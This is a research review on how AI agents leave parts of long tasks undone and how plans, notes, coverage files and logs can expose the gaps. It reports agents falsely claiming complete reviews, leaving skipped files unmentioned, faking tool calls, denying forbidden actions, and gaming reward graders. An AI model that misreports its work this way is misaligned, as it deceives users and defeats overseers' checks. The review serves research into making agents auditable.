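# Written notes, checklists and coverage files as a way to detect what AI agents leave out of long tasks

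## What is a silent omission, and what would make one auditable?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by calling tools repeatedly, with little human input between steps. A tool may open a file, run a test or search the web. The model requests a call, ordinary software carries it out and returns the result as text, and the model uses that text to choose its next call. People now give agents jobs such as auditing a code repository or cleaning a data set, go away, and come back to a short closing message.

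An agent can skip part of a long task without saying so when it reports its work. One proposed remedy is to have the agent write down, as it works, what it has seen, what it still has to do, and what happened to each item on its list. Whether a reader can find the skipped part from these notes depends on what they contain and what the reader can check them against.

### Why a long task outgrows the model's view of it

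The software around the model is its scaffold, which many engineers call a harness. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, defines the agent as whatever decides on the next action, and the harness as what supplies the control loop, the place where tools run, the memory and the recovery from failures. Because every tool call passes through the scaffold, the scaffold can record each call and its result in a tool-call log.

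The context window is the limited amount of text that a model can take into account at one time. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, instructions, tool definitions, tool results and the model's own output all use it up, and most of the company's current models have room for one million tokens (a token is a word or part of one). One test folder in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) contains 240 mathematical proofs totaling about 381,000 tokens, so reading it once would fill more than a third of such a window.

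Tasks are also getting longer. In November 2026 the evaluation nonprofit METR updated its estimates of how long a task AI models can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models have reached about a working week. The software engineer Addy Osmani argues in *Long-running Agents* that no context window now in prospect will hold a 24-hour run, and that models perform worse well before the window is full.

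Scaffolds handle this in two main ways. In compaction, a model summarises the conversation and the agent continues from the summary. In a context reset, a fresh session starts from a handoff file left by the previous one. Both lose detail. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* points out that compacted messages can be recovered only if they were stored. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long computer tasks, describes an agent gathering information early that had disappeared by the time it made the final product. When an agent reports on a long job, it may therefore be relying on a summary of what it did.

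### The plan, the notes, the report and the log

The overseer is the person or model that judges whether the agent did the task. An overseer may have four texts to go on.

The agent writes three of the four texts. Its plan sets out what it intends to do. Its working notes are the files it writes during the task about what it saw, did or left undone. Its final report is the closing message to the user. The scaffold writes the fourth text, the tool-call log.

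Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared plans, final reports and logs across 5,851 coding sessions by real developers. They call the plan and the report "narration", and describe the log as the only record that the agent does not compose. They did not treat working notes as a separate record, and they counted task lists that agents kept with a dedicated tool as plans. The typical session had 59 actions and the typical report made four claims. On average, a report referred to about one action in eleven. A report that mentioned every action would, as they note, be as long as the log, so brevity alone is not a fault. However, a reader cannot assume that an action missing from the report never happened.

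Working notes are partly narration and partly record. The agent chooses the words, but it has to call a tool to save them, and a complete log will include that call. An overseer with both the notes and the log can see when the agent wrote a given line, and whether that was before or after the work it refers to.

The log has its own drawback, which is its length. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) distinguishes visibility from auditability. A full record shows a reviewer everything that happened but not which events matter for a particular conclusion, and working that out by hand takes more work the longer the session runs.

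### Errors, omissions and declared gaps

One of Smyth and colleagues' test tasks shows the different ways a job can fall short. An agent gets a folder with the 100 code files of a billing service and has to write a one-page brief on the service's security. The planted defects include code that stores customers' full card numbers. The agent is also prompted to report how it scoped its review.

Suppose the agent opens 88 of the 100 files and writes a brief. If the brief says that the service encrypts card numbers when it doesn't, that is an error, and a reader who doubts the sentence can check it. If the brief was required to cover the card-number code but never mentions it because the code is in one of the 12 unopened files, that is an omission, and the brief has no sentence that would prompt the reader to check.

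What the agent discloses also matters. If it writes "I did not open the 12 files in the archive directory", that is a declared gap. The work is still incomplete, but the user can send the agent back or read those files herself. If the agent lists the risks it found and doesn't mention the 12 files, it has left a silent omission. If it writes that it read all 100, it has made an overclaim, a statement that work was done when the tool-call log shows it was not. This overclaim also hides a silent omission, but an agent can leave a silent omission without writing anything false. Smyth and colleagues label the three cases admission, omission and explicit overclaim, and group the last two as misleading. Their tests found all three, and the next section discusses the proportions.

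None of these definitions refers to intent. An agent may stay silent because it lost track, because it judged the remaining files unimportant, or because its training rewarded reports that look finished. The user is equally uninformed in each case. Leaving something out is not always wrong. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that drops incomplete records from a data analysis. The choice may be sensible, but it changes the population that the results describe, so the agent should tell the user.

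The size of the context window cannot fully explain these omissions. The billing-service folder holds about 17,000 tokens, which is 3.5% of the smallest window among the commercial models that Smyth and colleagues tested, and those models still left files unopened. Forgetting may well add to the problem on longer jobs.

Agents also tend to miss defects when they leave relevant files unread. Across the five test tasks, they reported a planted defect 83.2% of the time when they had read all the evidence for it, and 1.8% of the time when they had not.

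### What an overseer needs in order to find a gap

An omission is auditable when an overseer can establish that it happened without redoing the whole task. To do this, the overseer needs a list of what the task required, a status for every item, a pointer to evidence for each item marked "done", and a record from a source other than the agent. A coverage file has a row for each required item, with its status and pointer.

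The required list comes first because a log has no entry for a file that nobody opened, so an omission can be found only by comparison with a list of what should have been there. In the billing-service case, the folder listing can serve as that list, but even in a file review someone has to decide which files count. For a task built on a software team's backlog, Smyth and colleagues scored 519 documents and left out seven others, including an index and some meeting notes. Many tasks come with no such listing, and checking against a list cannot reveal a requirement that was never put on it. Sun and colleagues deleted conditions from the written requirements of software projects to see whether a monitoring model would notice that the code contained choices the document no longer specified. One of their examples is a missing rule for scoring unanswered questions, which could reverse a ranking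 of models.

The agent's plan is a poor substitute for a list of required items. It records what the agent meant to do, which may already be less than the user asked for. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that agents abandoned on average 27.7% of their stated steps, but developers were no more likely to later change the agent's code when it had departed from its plan. An abandoned step is therefore often just a change of method, and the required items still apply whatever method the agent uses.

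Every item then needs a status, including those the agent did not do. Without this requirement, agents write mostly about what they did. Of the 20,641 claims that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich extracted from final reports, 62.7% concerned an action, 32.0% an outcome, and only 5.3% something the agent had not done. If an agent is given 100 files and names only the 40 in which it found something interesting, the reader cannot tell whether it found nothing in the other 60 or never opened them. If the agent must mark each item "done", "skipped" or "does not apply", a blank shows the reader which items are unaccounted for, though the agent can still give a false status.

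A claim of "done" needs an evidence pointer, which is a reference to something checkable, such as a log entry, a line in a file or a test result. In one session that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich examined by hand, the agent had reported that all tests passed, but the log showed that it had searched through the test files and never run a test. If the agent had been required to cite the test run, it would have had none to cite. Pointers also save the overseer work, because the overseer can go straight from the claim to the place that should support it. LEDGER builds such links after the fact, tying an agent's claims to the actions, files and checks behind them.

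A pointer to a piece of evidence proves only what that evidence proves. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single defective proof to certify. In the runs where the model approved it, the model restated the faulty step in its correct form and then reported that it had checked the argument line by line. A log entry would have confirmed that the file was open, but not that the model had checked the proof, because no tool call corresponds to checking a step.

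The last requirement is an outside record. Without it, the overseer has only the agent's word that the pointers refer to anything real, and that word may not be reliable. In an engineering post on harness design, Anthropic reports that agents asked to evaluate their own work tend to praise it confidently, even when a human can see that it is mediocre. The tool-call log can serve as the outside record if the agent cannot alter it. In Anthropic's hosted agent service, the log is append-only, so new events can be added but old ones cannot be changed, and it sits outside the environment where the model's code runs. This protection matters because agents may fake tool calls. In an incident involving OpenAI's agents, a METR investigation cited by Smyth and colleagues found clear evidence of this in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts.

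A log can also be incomplete. Kim and colleagues captured events with hooks, small programs that run when an agent starts or finishes an action. They found that these hooks may miss some tool calls, so they also keep a copy of the full transcript and mark any rows their software fails to recognise. Otherwise, an overseer might mistake a recording failure for skipped work.

With a list and a log, an auditor can detect some omissions without any notes from the agent. Smyth and colleagues measured coverage by searching the tool results for lines of text that occur in only one file; if no such line from a file appeared, the agent had not read it. This works because reading a file leaves its text in the log. Considering whether each part of a program checks the user's permissions leaves much less evidence, and the agent's own row in its notes may be the only guide to where in the log to look.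 Notes add the most in tasks of this second kind, where a false "done" is also hardest to disprove.

### Three reasons to make an agent take notes

Most of the engineering literature on agents' notes is about memory. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes agents that save notes outside the context window and read them back later. One of them kept tallies and maps while playing Pokémon for thousands of steps. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long running agents* compares the problem to a software project whose engineers work in shifts, each arriving with no memory of the previous shift. A note works as memory if the next session can use it to continue the work.

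Notes can also make the agent do more of the task. In the post on harness design, one agent builds an application while a second tests it, and before each stage the two agree in writing on what counts as done. One stage had 27 criteria. When the work fell short, the builder got it back with a list of faults. Notes used this way succeed if they lead to a better application.

The third purpose, and the one at issue here, is disclosure, which means letting someone else see what the agent did not do. It can conflict with the other two. For memory, Anthropic advises keeping the smallest set of useful tokens and discarding old tool results. An auditor wants those results kept, along with routine entries such as a line for every file in which the agent found nothing. A memory note can also pass an omission on to the next session. If a handoff file wrongly marks a directory as finished, the agent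 has no reason to open it in that session.

Completing more of a task does not make an agent more candid about the rest. Smyth and colleagues ran 1,200 further reviews, requiring agents in half of them to hand parts of the job to subagents (helper agents that each work in a separate context window) and forbidding it in the other half. With subagents, the average share of files opened rose from 86.9% to 97.3%, and the number of incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195. But agents hid or denied the gap in 93.8% of the incomplete reviews with subagents, compared with 80.7% without them. Users would have received fewer misleading reports in total, but an incomplete review was less likely to come with a warning.

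## How often do agents leave work out without saying so?

OverclaimBench, a suite of file-review tests by Smyth and colleagues, measures unreported omissions most directly. The agent left at least one file unopened in about two-thirds of runs, and in four out of five of those runs it did not warn the user. Rates of misreporting in other studies range from 0.1% of conversations to 37% of work reports, partly because the studies count different things.

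### How OverclaimBench finds a gap

The suite has five tasks, each ending in a one-page brief. One is the billing-service audit described earlier. In the others, agents review the security of a cloud infrastructure from its 100 configuration files, decide whether a payments service of 221 files is ready for release, vet 240 mathematical proofs, and turn a software team's 519 backlog documents into a plan for its next round of work. The prompts don't pressure agents to cut corners.

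Smyth and colleagues ran each task 20 times with each of twelve models. Eight were commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, which ran in their makers' command-line tools. The other four were open-weight models, which anyone can download, and ran in Anthropic's Claude Code. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code tasks, which left 1,140 runs.

A file counted as "touched" if it passed the unique-line test described earlier, whether the main agent or a subagent read it. The test is generous because an agent that sees one unique line in a search gets credit for the whole file. Seeing only a file's name, or running a command on a file without displaying its contents, does not count.

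The researchers also planted between one and four defects in each task and listed every line an agent would need to see to identify them. To check that the defects were findable, they gave a model only the relevant files. The model had to report the defect when it was present, and not report it when the researchers had repaired it or withheld one of the files. Any defect an agent missed in the full task was therefore one that a model could find when given only the relevant files.

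Software checked whether each run had touched every file. For the 774 runs that had not, Claude Opus 4.8 read the report and the list of untouched files, then judged whether the report admitted the gap, left it out or explicitly claimed full coverage. Smyth and colleagues repeated each judgement eight times, and all eight agreed in 91.1% of cases. Most disagreements were over whether a report had left out the gap or claimed full coverage, both of which count as misleading.

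### What agents said about the files they skipped

The 774 incomplete runs make up 67.9% of the total. Agents admitted the gap in 152 of them, left it unmentioned in 213 and claimed a complete review in 409, so 80.4% of the incomplete runs were misleading. Every model misled the user in more than half of its incomplete runs, from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna. Opus 5 always either admitted the gap or claimed to have read everything. Grok-4.6 mostly left gaps unmentioned, with 54 omissions and 8 false claims.

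Some of the claims were far from true. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs and reported that it had read all of them in full. Opus 5 reported reading all 221 modules of the payments service, "not a sample", after opening 175. One of the 46 it skipped contained a planted defect. GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" and listed the areas it had inspected. Both statements were accurate, but it had never opened 85 of the modules.

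The prompts had already asked for a statement of scope, but the statements agents gave were often false or left out the unread files. In one proof review, however, Opus 5 gave an honest answer. It said that it had read 74 proofs line by line, gave the number from each folder, and described the 113 unread proofs in one folder as the main gap.

Like the billing-service folder, the other four would fit in every commercial model's context window. The largest, the proof collection, would fill 76% of the smallest window. Smyth and colleagues could not rule out context limits for the open-weight models, which misled the user in 65.0% to 85.1% of their incomplete runs.

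It is harder to say how far the 67.9% applies elsewhere. It understates how much material went unread, because only 19.3% of runs read every distinctive line, and among the runs that touched every file, 17.8% read fewer than half of the lines. But the researchers designed the tasks to demand a thorough review, because simpler collections did not reliably produce the behaviour. Agents may well leave fewer gaps in everyday jobs.

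Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects in 58.2% of checks, compared with 32.4% for agents that had touched every file. The false claim did not cause the misses. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 76.8%, in part because admissions were more common in the proof review, where the defects were harder to detect. But those agents had warned the user that the review was partial, while a user who is told that the agent read everything has little reason to check again.

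### When agents delegate the reading

In the delegation experiment described in the previous section, which used six of the models, using subagents raised file coverage but also raised the share of incomplete reviews that were misleading, from 80.7% to 93.8%.

| Result | Subagents forbidden (600 runs) | Subagents required (600 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 258 | 405 |
| Admitted the gap | 66 | 12 |
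| Left the gap unmentioned | 69 | 85 |
| Claimed a complete review | 207 | 98 |

Reports were misleading for 276 of the 342 incomplete reviews without subagents (80.7%) and 183 of the 195 with them (93.8%). There were fewer misleading reports with subagents, but they made up a larger share of a smaller group. Subagents finished many reviews that would otherwise have fallen short, and the ones still incomplete are not a random sample of the original 342. If subagents mostly closed gaps that an agent working alone would have admitted, the misleading share would rise even if no agent had become less candid.

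That cannot be the whole explanation, because finishing more reviews can only reduce the number of unmentioned omissions, and that number rose from 69 to 85. The increase came from the three Claude models, which left gaps unmentioned in none of their 159 incomplete reviews when working alone, but in 18 of 85 when using subagents. OpenAI's three models hardly changed, since they had already misled the user in nearly all of their incomplete reviews when working alone.

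One possible reason is that a lead agent usually gets a summary from each subagent and does not see which files the subagent opened. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic acknowledging that Opus 5 sometimes passes on subagents' claims without verifying them. If that happened here, the lead agent may not have known about the gap it failed to disclose.

### Misreporting in real coding sessions

OverclaimBench uses invented tasks, but Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 20,574 real sessions from 1,639 code repositories in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*. With the help of a language model, they found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to something it had done. In 22.58% of these episodes, the agent had misreported the state of its work, typically by announcing success or completion too early.

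The 22.58% figure is the share of disputes, not sessions, in which agents misreported. The data also include only problems that a developer noticed and complained about in the chat, so omissions that nobody noticed are missing.

Between February 2025 and April 2026, disputes became less frequent, but misreporting made up a growing share of them. When Tang and colleagues analysed code-editor and command-line sessions separately, the increase in that share was not statistically significant in either group. Misreporting accounts for more of the disputes in command-line sessions (26.66%, against 20.36% in editors), and these sessions became more common in the later months, which may explain part of the trend.

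Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, looked for misreporting that users had not complained about. They compared a random sample of 435 work reports, drawn from one of the same two collections of sessions, with the logs of the work that preceded each report. In 162 reports (37.24%), they found at least one claim that the log contradicted or did not support.

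Many such claims have nothing to do with skipped work. For example, an agent may miscount files or name the wrong cause for a bug. The random sample isn't broken down by type, but Yang and colleagues classified a separate set of 339 claims that agents had retracted or corrected after a user challenged them. The largest group, 32.4%, overstated how complete the work was. In one case, the user asked for a dropdown menu for choosing domains. The agent updated one form, the software built successfully, and the agent reported that all changes were in place, but other controls on the same page still had the old text boxes.

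The 37.24% also excludes cases where a report never mentions a skipped item. Yang and colleagues checked the claims that reports made, and these omissions involve no false claim. Smyth and colleagues could count such cases because they had a complete list of the files.

### Skipped steps in customer service

Required work can also be a step in a procedure. In *CXBENCH*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 120 customer-service tasks in banking, telecommunications, insurance, healthcare, utilities and government benefits. In one task, a customer disputes a bank transaction. If the bank requires written confirmation of an oral complaint, under US rules it must tell the customer so and say where to send the confirmation. An agent can file the dispute correctly without giving that notice, and the bank's records will look the same either way.

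Yu and colleagues scored the outcome and the procedure separately. Of 840 runs, 69.29% reached the right outcome, but only 13.81% both reached it and followed the required procedure. The gap was widest in banking, where 94.29% of runs reached the right outcome and 5.71% did both.

Not all of these failures are omissions, because an agent can also break a rule by doing something, such as making a misleading promise. A single failed item, however minor, was enough to fail a run. Of the 466 runs that passed on outcome but failed on procedure, 329 failed on procedure only because of a judging model's assessment. An expert who reviewed 120 runs agreed with 95.4% of the judge's failure verdicts, but the researchers had used those runs to develop the judge, so it could be less accurate on new ones. CXBench shows that agents often skip steps without the final result revealing it, but it does not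 measure whether they lie about skipping them.

A later banking study, *The Harness Is the Model* (Huyut, 2026), did check what agents told the customer. Huyut ran four open-weight models through 3,120 short conversations with customers of a simulated bank, varying the scaffold around each model and scoring the actions the agents took. A rule-based check found explicit claims of actions the agent had not performed in only 0.1% of conversations.

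The agents did misreport, but by denying actions they had taken. The agent broke a bank rule in 287 conversations, and in 26.1% of these, two judging models agreed that it had denied taking the action that broke the rule. Typically, the agent cancelled a loan after the cancellation deadline, then told the customer that the deadline had passed and it could not cancel. Huyut cautions that the customer's second message followed a script that assumed the agent had refused, which may have prompted some of the denials.

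### Why the figures differ so much

| Source | What counts | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smyth and colleagues | Gap denied or left unmentioned | 774 incomplete reviews | 80.4% |
| Smyth and colleagues | False claim of a complete review | 1,140 reviews | 35.9% |
| Yang and colleagues | At least one false or unsupported claim | 435 work reports | 37.24% |
| Tang and colleagues | Misreported state of the work | 16,118 disputes | 22.58% |
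| Yu and colleagues | Right outcome, procedure not followed | 840 runs | 55.48% |
| Huyut | Explicit claim of an action not taken | 3,120 conversations | 0.1% |

Huyut's figure is lower than the others in large part because his agents usually did what the task required, so they had little unfinished work to hide. His results imply that a missing action was the agent's sole fault in only about 40 conversations. His 0.1% figure for explicit false claims amounts to about three conversations, less than a tenth as many. That proportion is still well below the 52.8% of incomplete reviews in which Smyth and colleagues found a false claim of completeness, but it is much closer than 0.1% is. Huyut also checked only for explicit claims, so he would have missed an agent that said nothing.

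Task length probably explains some of the remaining difference. A bank conversation has two customer messages and a few actions, each logged separately. A claim to have reviewed 519 documents summarises hundreds of actions, so it can be wrong even if the agent invented none of them. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how errors build up in longer work. It covers 2,518 agent runs, some as long as 200 steps, in which human annotators marked the first mistake. In 38.5% of the runs that contained a mistake, the agent never noticed the first one, and after one wrong step the next was 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong.

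An agent cannot disclose a mistake that it has not noticed, but this explains the false claims in OverclaimBench less well, because an agent working alone there had its own record of the files it had opened. Agents that had read under a tenth of the material also falsely claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it.

Difficulty may matter separately from length. Rahman and colleagues found that whether agents recovered from mistakes depended on the task and on the feedback they got from it. A coding agent can see from a failing test that something is wrong, but it gets no such signal when it leaves a file unopened. Smyth and colleagues cite METR's finding that cheating is concentrated in its hardest tasks. None of these experiments varied only length or only difficulty, so they cannot show how much each contributes.

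### Why agents might overclaim

Smyth and colleagues suggest two explanations. Both start from the possibility that training fails to distinguish finishing a task from appearing to finish it.

In reinforcement learning, developers have a model attempt tasks, score the attempts, and adjust the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The grader may see only the final report, or may not check it against the log. A model could then score higher by claiming full coverage than by disclosing a gap, and would learn to overclaim. This is specification gaming, in which a system scores well on a measure without achieving what the measure was meant to capture. Ryan Greenblatt had earlier described agents that oversell unfinished work in similar terms.

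There is some evidence that training can reward models for appearing to succeed. OpenAI attributed false claims by an earlier model, o3, to graders that had rewarded attempts for looking successful. Yang and colleagues describe a comparable case in Qwen-AgentWorld, a model trained to predict what tools would return. It learned to add assurances of success to its predictions, which raised its scores from a judging model without making the predictions more accurate. Tang and colleagues found weaker evidence. Coding mistakes made up a shrinking share of disputes and misreporting a growing one, as one might expect if developers check code more carefully than reports when assigning rewards.

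The other explanation is goal misgeneralisation, where a model learns a goal that matches the intended one during training but differs from it later. If the training tasks were easy enough that the model always finished them, "report that the work is done" and "do the work and report it" would have earned the same reward. The difference would show up only on a task long or tedious enough for the model to stop early. Smyth and colleagues offer this as an interpretation and have no direct evidence for it. Training records could help distinguish the two explanations, since specification gaming requires that false reports earned rewards during training and goal misgeneralisation does not. METR's finding about hard tasks fits either explanation, because harder tasks take more effort to do but not to claim as done.

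Some misreports may have a simpler cause. In one of Huyut's scaffolds, the model listed its actions and then wrote its message to the customer, all in a single reply. Sometimes it corrected its date calculation halfway through the message, after it had listed the forbidden cancellation, and the scaffold then carried out the list. Denials were most common in this arrangement, at 41.3% of rule violations. Checking the message against the actions before sending it might have caught these denials.

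Training can reward honesty directly, but the results so far do not show that this is enough. OpenAI reported that it reduced o3's false claims by giving the model impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models, which OpenAI released after that work, still misled the user in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench. One reason may be that an impossible task gives the model an obvious failure to report, whereas in a file review the agent could have finished and chose when to stop.

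### Evidence on newer models

The models in OverclaimBench are no longer the newest. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6-sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Those flags cover misaligned behaviour in general, so Astra could have improved without becoming more candid about skipped work. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It complies more often when a system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) tells it to assert something it knows to be false. The tasks in OverclaimBench never call for a false statement, so this result may not apply to them either.

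The study by Yang and colleagues dates from November 2026, but the sampled sessions took place between January and April, so it provides little evidence about models released since. Running OverclaimBench on the newer models would give a direct comparison. Smyth and colleagues have kept the files and planted defects private so that future models cannot learn them in training, but plan to share them with vetted researchers on request.

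## Why are omissions harder to notice than errors?

Smyth and colleagues could find the unopened files because they had a full list of the folder's files and software to compare it with the log. Most people who receive an agent's report have only the report. They can try to notice what it doesn't mention or ask a second model whether anything is missing. Language models are bad at noticing missing text, and much better at spotting added or changed text. People miss omissions too, but it is less clear that they miss them more often than errors.

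### Finding the lines that someone removed

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can list the lines removed from a document when they are given both the original and the shortened copy. The 4,302 test items came from poems, sequences of numbers, and pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code). About one line in ten was missing, and the two versions together averaged only 5,000 tokens. Fu and colleagues point out that a simple program could solve the whole test.

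Answers were scored by F1, which penalises a model both for failing to list missing lines and for listing lines that aren't missing. Without the second penalty, a model could get full marks by copying out the entire original. Of the 14 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest average, 71.2%, followed by Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 69.6%. GPT-4.1 scored 49.3%. On pull requests, no model scored above 40.0%.

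Fu and colleagues then reversed the task for three of the models. They inserted lines about Harry Potter into the poems and pull requests, at the same rate, and asked the models to find them.

| Model | Poems, lines added | Poems, lines removed | Pull requests, lines added | Pull requests, lines removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99.5% | 73.5% | 97.1% | 35.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 99.5% | 30.2% | 92.1% | 31.3% |
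| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.5% | 32.8% | 86.2% | 29.0% |

On average, the models scored 56.9 percentage points lower on removed lines than on added ones. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because the prompt told the models that the added lines were about Harry Potter. A reader can spot such a line in an old poem without seeing the original, but can find a removed line only by comparing the two versions.

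Fu and colleagues suggest that omissions are harder to notice because of attention, the mechanism a transformer (the design behind most language models) uses to draw on the text it has read. The model computes a query, compares it with a key for each piece of text, and draws most heavily on the pieces whose keys match best. The model can find an added line by its keys, but a removed line has no keys in the edited copy, so a query has nothing to match at the gap.

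To test the attention explanation, Fu and colleagues put a marker reading "missing line" wherever they had removed text. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average score rose from 66.9% to 83.3%, GPT-4.1-mini's from 35.5% to 52.1%, and Llama 4 Maverick's from 40.2% to 62.1%. Relative to the original scores, the gain averaged 41.9%. A row of underscores also helped, though less. These results fit the explanation but don't prove it, because a marker shows any reader where to look, whether or not it relies on attention. The study did not examine the models' attention directly.

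Models also tended to do worse when fewer lines were missing. If the same holds for agents' reports, a nearly complete review could be harder to check than one with large gaps. Letting a model reason before it answered helped a little, raising Gemini's score from 63.6% to 71.2% and Claude's from 66.9% to 69.6%, but it used an average of 8,000 extra tokens.

All 14 models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to how current models would do. Even a perfect score on AbsenceBench would not show that a model can notice omissions in general, as Fu and colleagues acknowledge, because the test covers only exact deletions and supplies the original for comparison. An agent's report, by contrast, summarizes the log in different words and leaves out most of it for good reasons.

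### Clinical notes with one fact missing

A closer parallel comes from medicine, where AI scribes listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. The transcript of the consultation corresponds to an agent's log, and the note to its report. A second model, called an *LLM judge*, can compare the note with the transcript and flag problems. LLM judges are attractive here because scribes produce so many notes that clinicians struggle to check each one properly before signing it, as *One note in three* (2026), an audit of three commercial scribes, describes.

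Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, measured how well LLM judges detect omissions. They needed notes in which a particular fact was known to be missing. They could not use clinicians' notes as the answer key, because all 98 they audited differed from the transcript in some way that mattered. Instead, they had models list the facts in each transcript and repair the note until it covered the list, and then they removed one fact from the note.

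Attempts to remove a fact completely from a note failed 44% of the time, mostly because the fact still appeared elsewhere or the note no longer read naturally. Fox and colleagues ended up with 500 pairs, each made up of a clean note and a flawed version of it. The flawed note lacked a fact in 298 pairs and contained something added or altered in the other 202. The consultations were acted, simulated or invented, so no real patients were involved.

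The eight judge designs tested covered every combination of three choices. Some judges checked only whether the transcript supported the note, while others also checked whether the note left out anything important. Each judge gave either a yes/no verdict or a score from 0 to 10, and answered either once or eight times with the answers combined.

The main measure, paired discrimination, is how often the judge scored the flawed note below its clean version, with ties counting as half. Guessing would give 0.5. The eight designs scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions.

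In practice, a judge has only one note, with no clean version to compare it with. To be usable, it must flag many of the flawed notes and few of the clean ones. None of the eight designs met this standard. The best design that gave scores flagged 8.3% of the notes with omissions and 6.5% of the clean notes, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Fox and colleagues also ran two of the designs with a newer model from another company, Gemini 3.1 Pro. It still scored higher on added or altered content (0.95 and 0.96) than on omissions (0.55 and 0.68). However, one of the two designs now flagged about 20% of the notes with omissions and only 2% of the clean ones. Gemini could reason briefly before answering and the original GPT-family judge could not, so the improvement may come from the reasoning, the model or both. Either way, how many omissions a judge catches depends on more than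 the wording of the question.

### Remedies that did not work

When Fox and colleagues told the judge in the yes/no designs to look for missing information, it flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with omissions, up from under 10%. It also flagged 32% of the clean notes, up from between 7% and 9%, so it had not become much better at telling the two apart. Asking for a score instead of a verdict lowered both rates, and asking eight times made only a small difference.

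Fox and colleagues work at a company that sells evaluation tools, and one of the company's own judges had an instruction that omissions are not errors. Deleting the instruction did not improve detection, but adding an explicit request to report clinically significant omissions raised it from 13.1% to 25.6% with no increase in false alarms. However, the judge was already flagging 12.1% of clean notes, above the 10% that Fox and colleagues consider the maximum acceptable in a working system.

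They also tried GEPA, a program that tests a prompt and rewrites it based on the mistakes, but its improvements disappeared on consultations that GEPA had not used. Letting a plain judge reason at greater length worked better, and raised its paired discrimination on omissions from 0.57 to 0.67. Its results on added and altered content also improved, so the gap between omissions and those errors remained.

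Fox and colleagues argue that these remedies failed because a judge asked "is anything missing?" has nothing to examine. The judge can check a wrong drug dose against the transcript, but when a note leaves out an allergy, every sentence in it may still be correct. They cite Wenhui Chen and colleagues (2026), who similarly found that models reviewing answer keys with planted defects caught wrongly inserted items six to seven times as often as omitted ones. To confirm that a list is complete, a reviewer must first work out what should be on it.

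### Listing the facts and checking each one

What did work was to make the judge name the items first. Fox and colleagues built a pipeline that does this in separate steps:

1. A model reads the transcript, but not the note, and lists the clinically important facts. There are about 39 per consultation.
2. Another model removes facts that are duplicates or that the transcript doesn't support, and grades how much each of the others matters.
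3. A model takes each fact in turn and decides whether the note contains it fully, partly or not at all.
4. The pipeline flags the note if any fact graded critical is absent.

The alternative is a single prompt from an early GEPA search. It told the judge to list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note, but the judge couldn't do this during the search because it had no room to reason. When Fox and colleagues later gave it that room, the judge scored nearly all clean notes at exactly 10, so they could flag any note that scored lower. They ran the prompt three times on each note and took the majority result.

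| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Clean notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Open question, score from 0 to 10, eight answers | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Open question, yes/no verdict, eight answers | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Pipeline | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Single prompt with room to reason | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The pipeline missed about three-quarters of the notes with a missing fact, and the single prompt missed nearly two-thirds. Both did better on omissions graded critical, of which the pipeline flagged 39.7% and the single prompt 58.9%. The pipeline costs more to run, but its output identifies the missing fact. The single prompt returns only a low score, so someone has to reread the whole note to find what is missing.

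Fox and colleagues estimate that the list accounts for about a third of the improvement and separate verdicts on each fact account for the rest. When they gave an ordinary judge the pipeline's list but still asked for one overall score, paired discrimination on omissions rose from 0.57 to 0.63. It reached 0.79 when a judge had to give a separate verdict on every fact in a similar list. For an agent's notes, this suggests that giving the overseer a list of required items will help much less than requiring an answer for each one.

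An overseer who looks only at average coverage can also miss omissions. Clean notes covered 95.3% of the facts on their list on average, and notes with an omission covered 92.9%, because one missing fact among 38 hardly changes an average. On a smaller set of notes, Fox and colleagues compared two ways of using the same verdicts, at the same rate of false alarms. Flagging notes whose average fell below a threshold caught 7.6% of the notes with omissions, while flagging any note with a critical fact judged absent caught 20.6%. Similarly, an agent's statement that it has covered 98% of its list could hide a serious gap.

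The list also has to leave out facts that don't matter. A cruder method checked about 62 facts per consultation without auditing them first. It flagged 98.7% of clean notes, because no sensible note contains every detail of a conversation.

### How far to trust the clinical results

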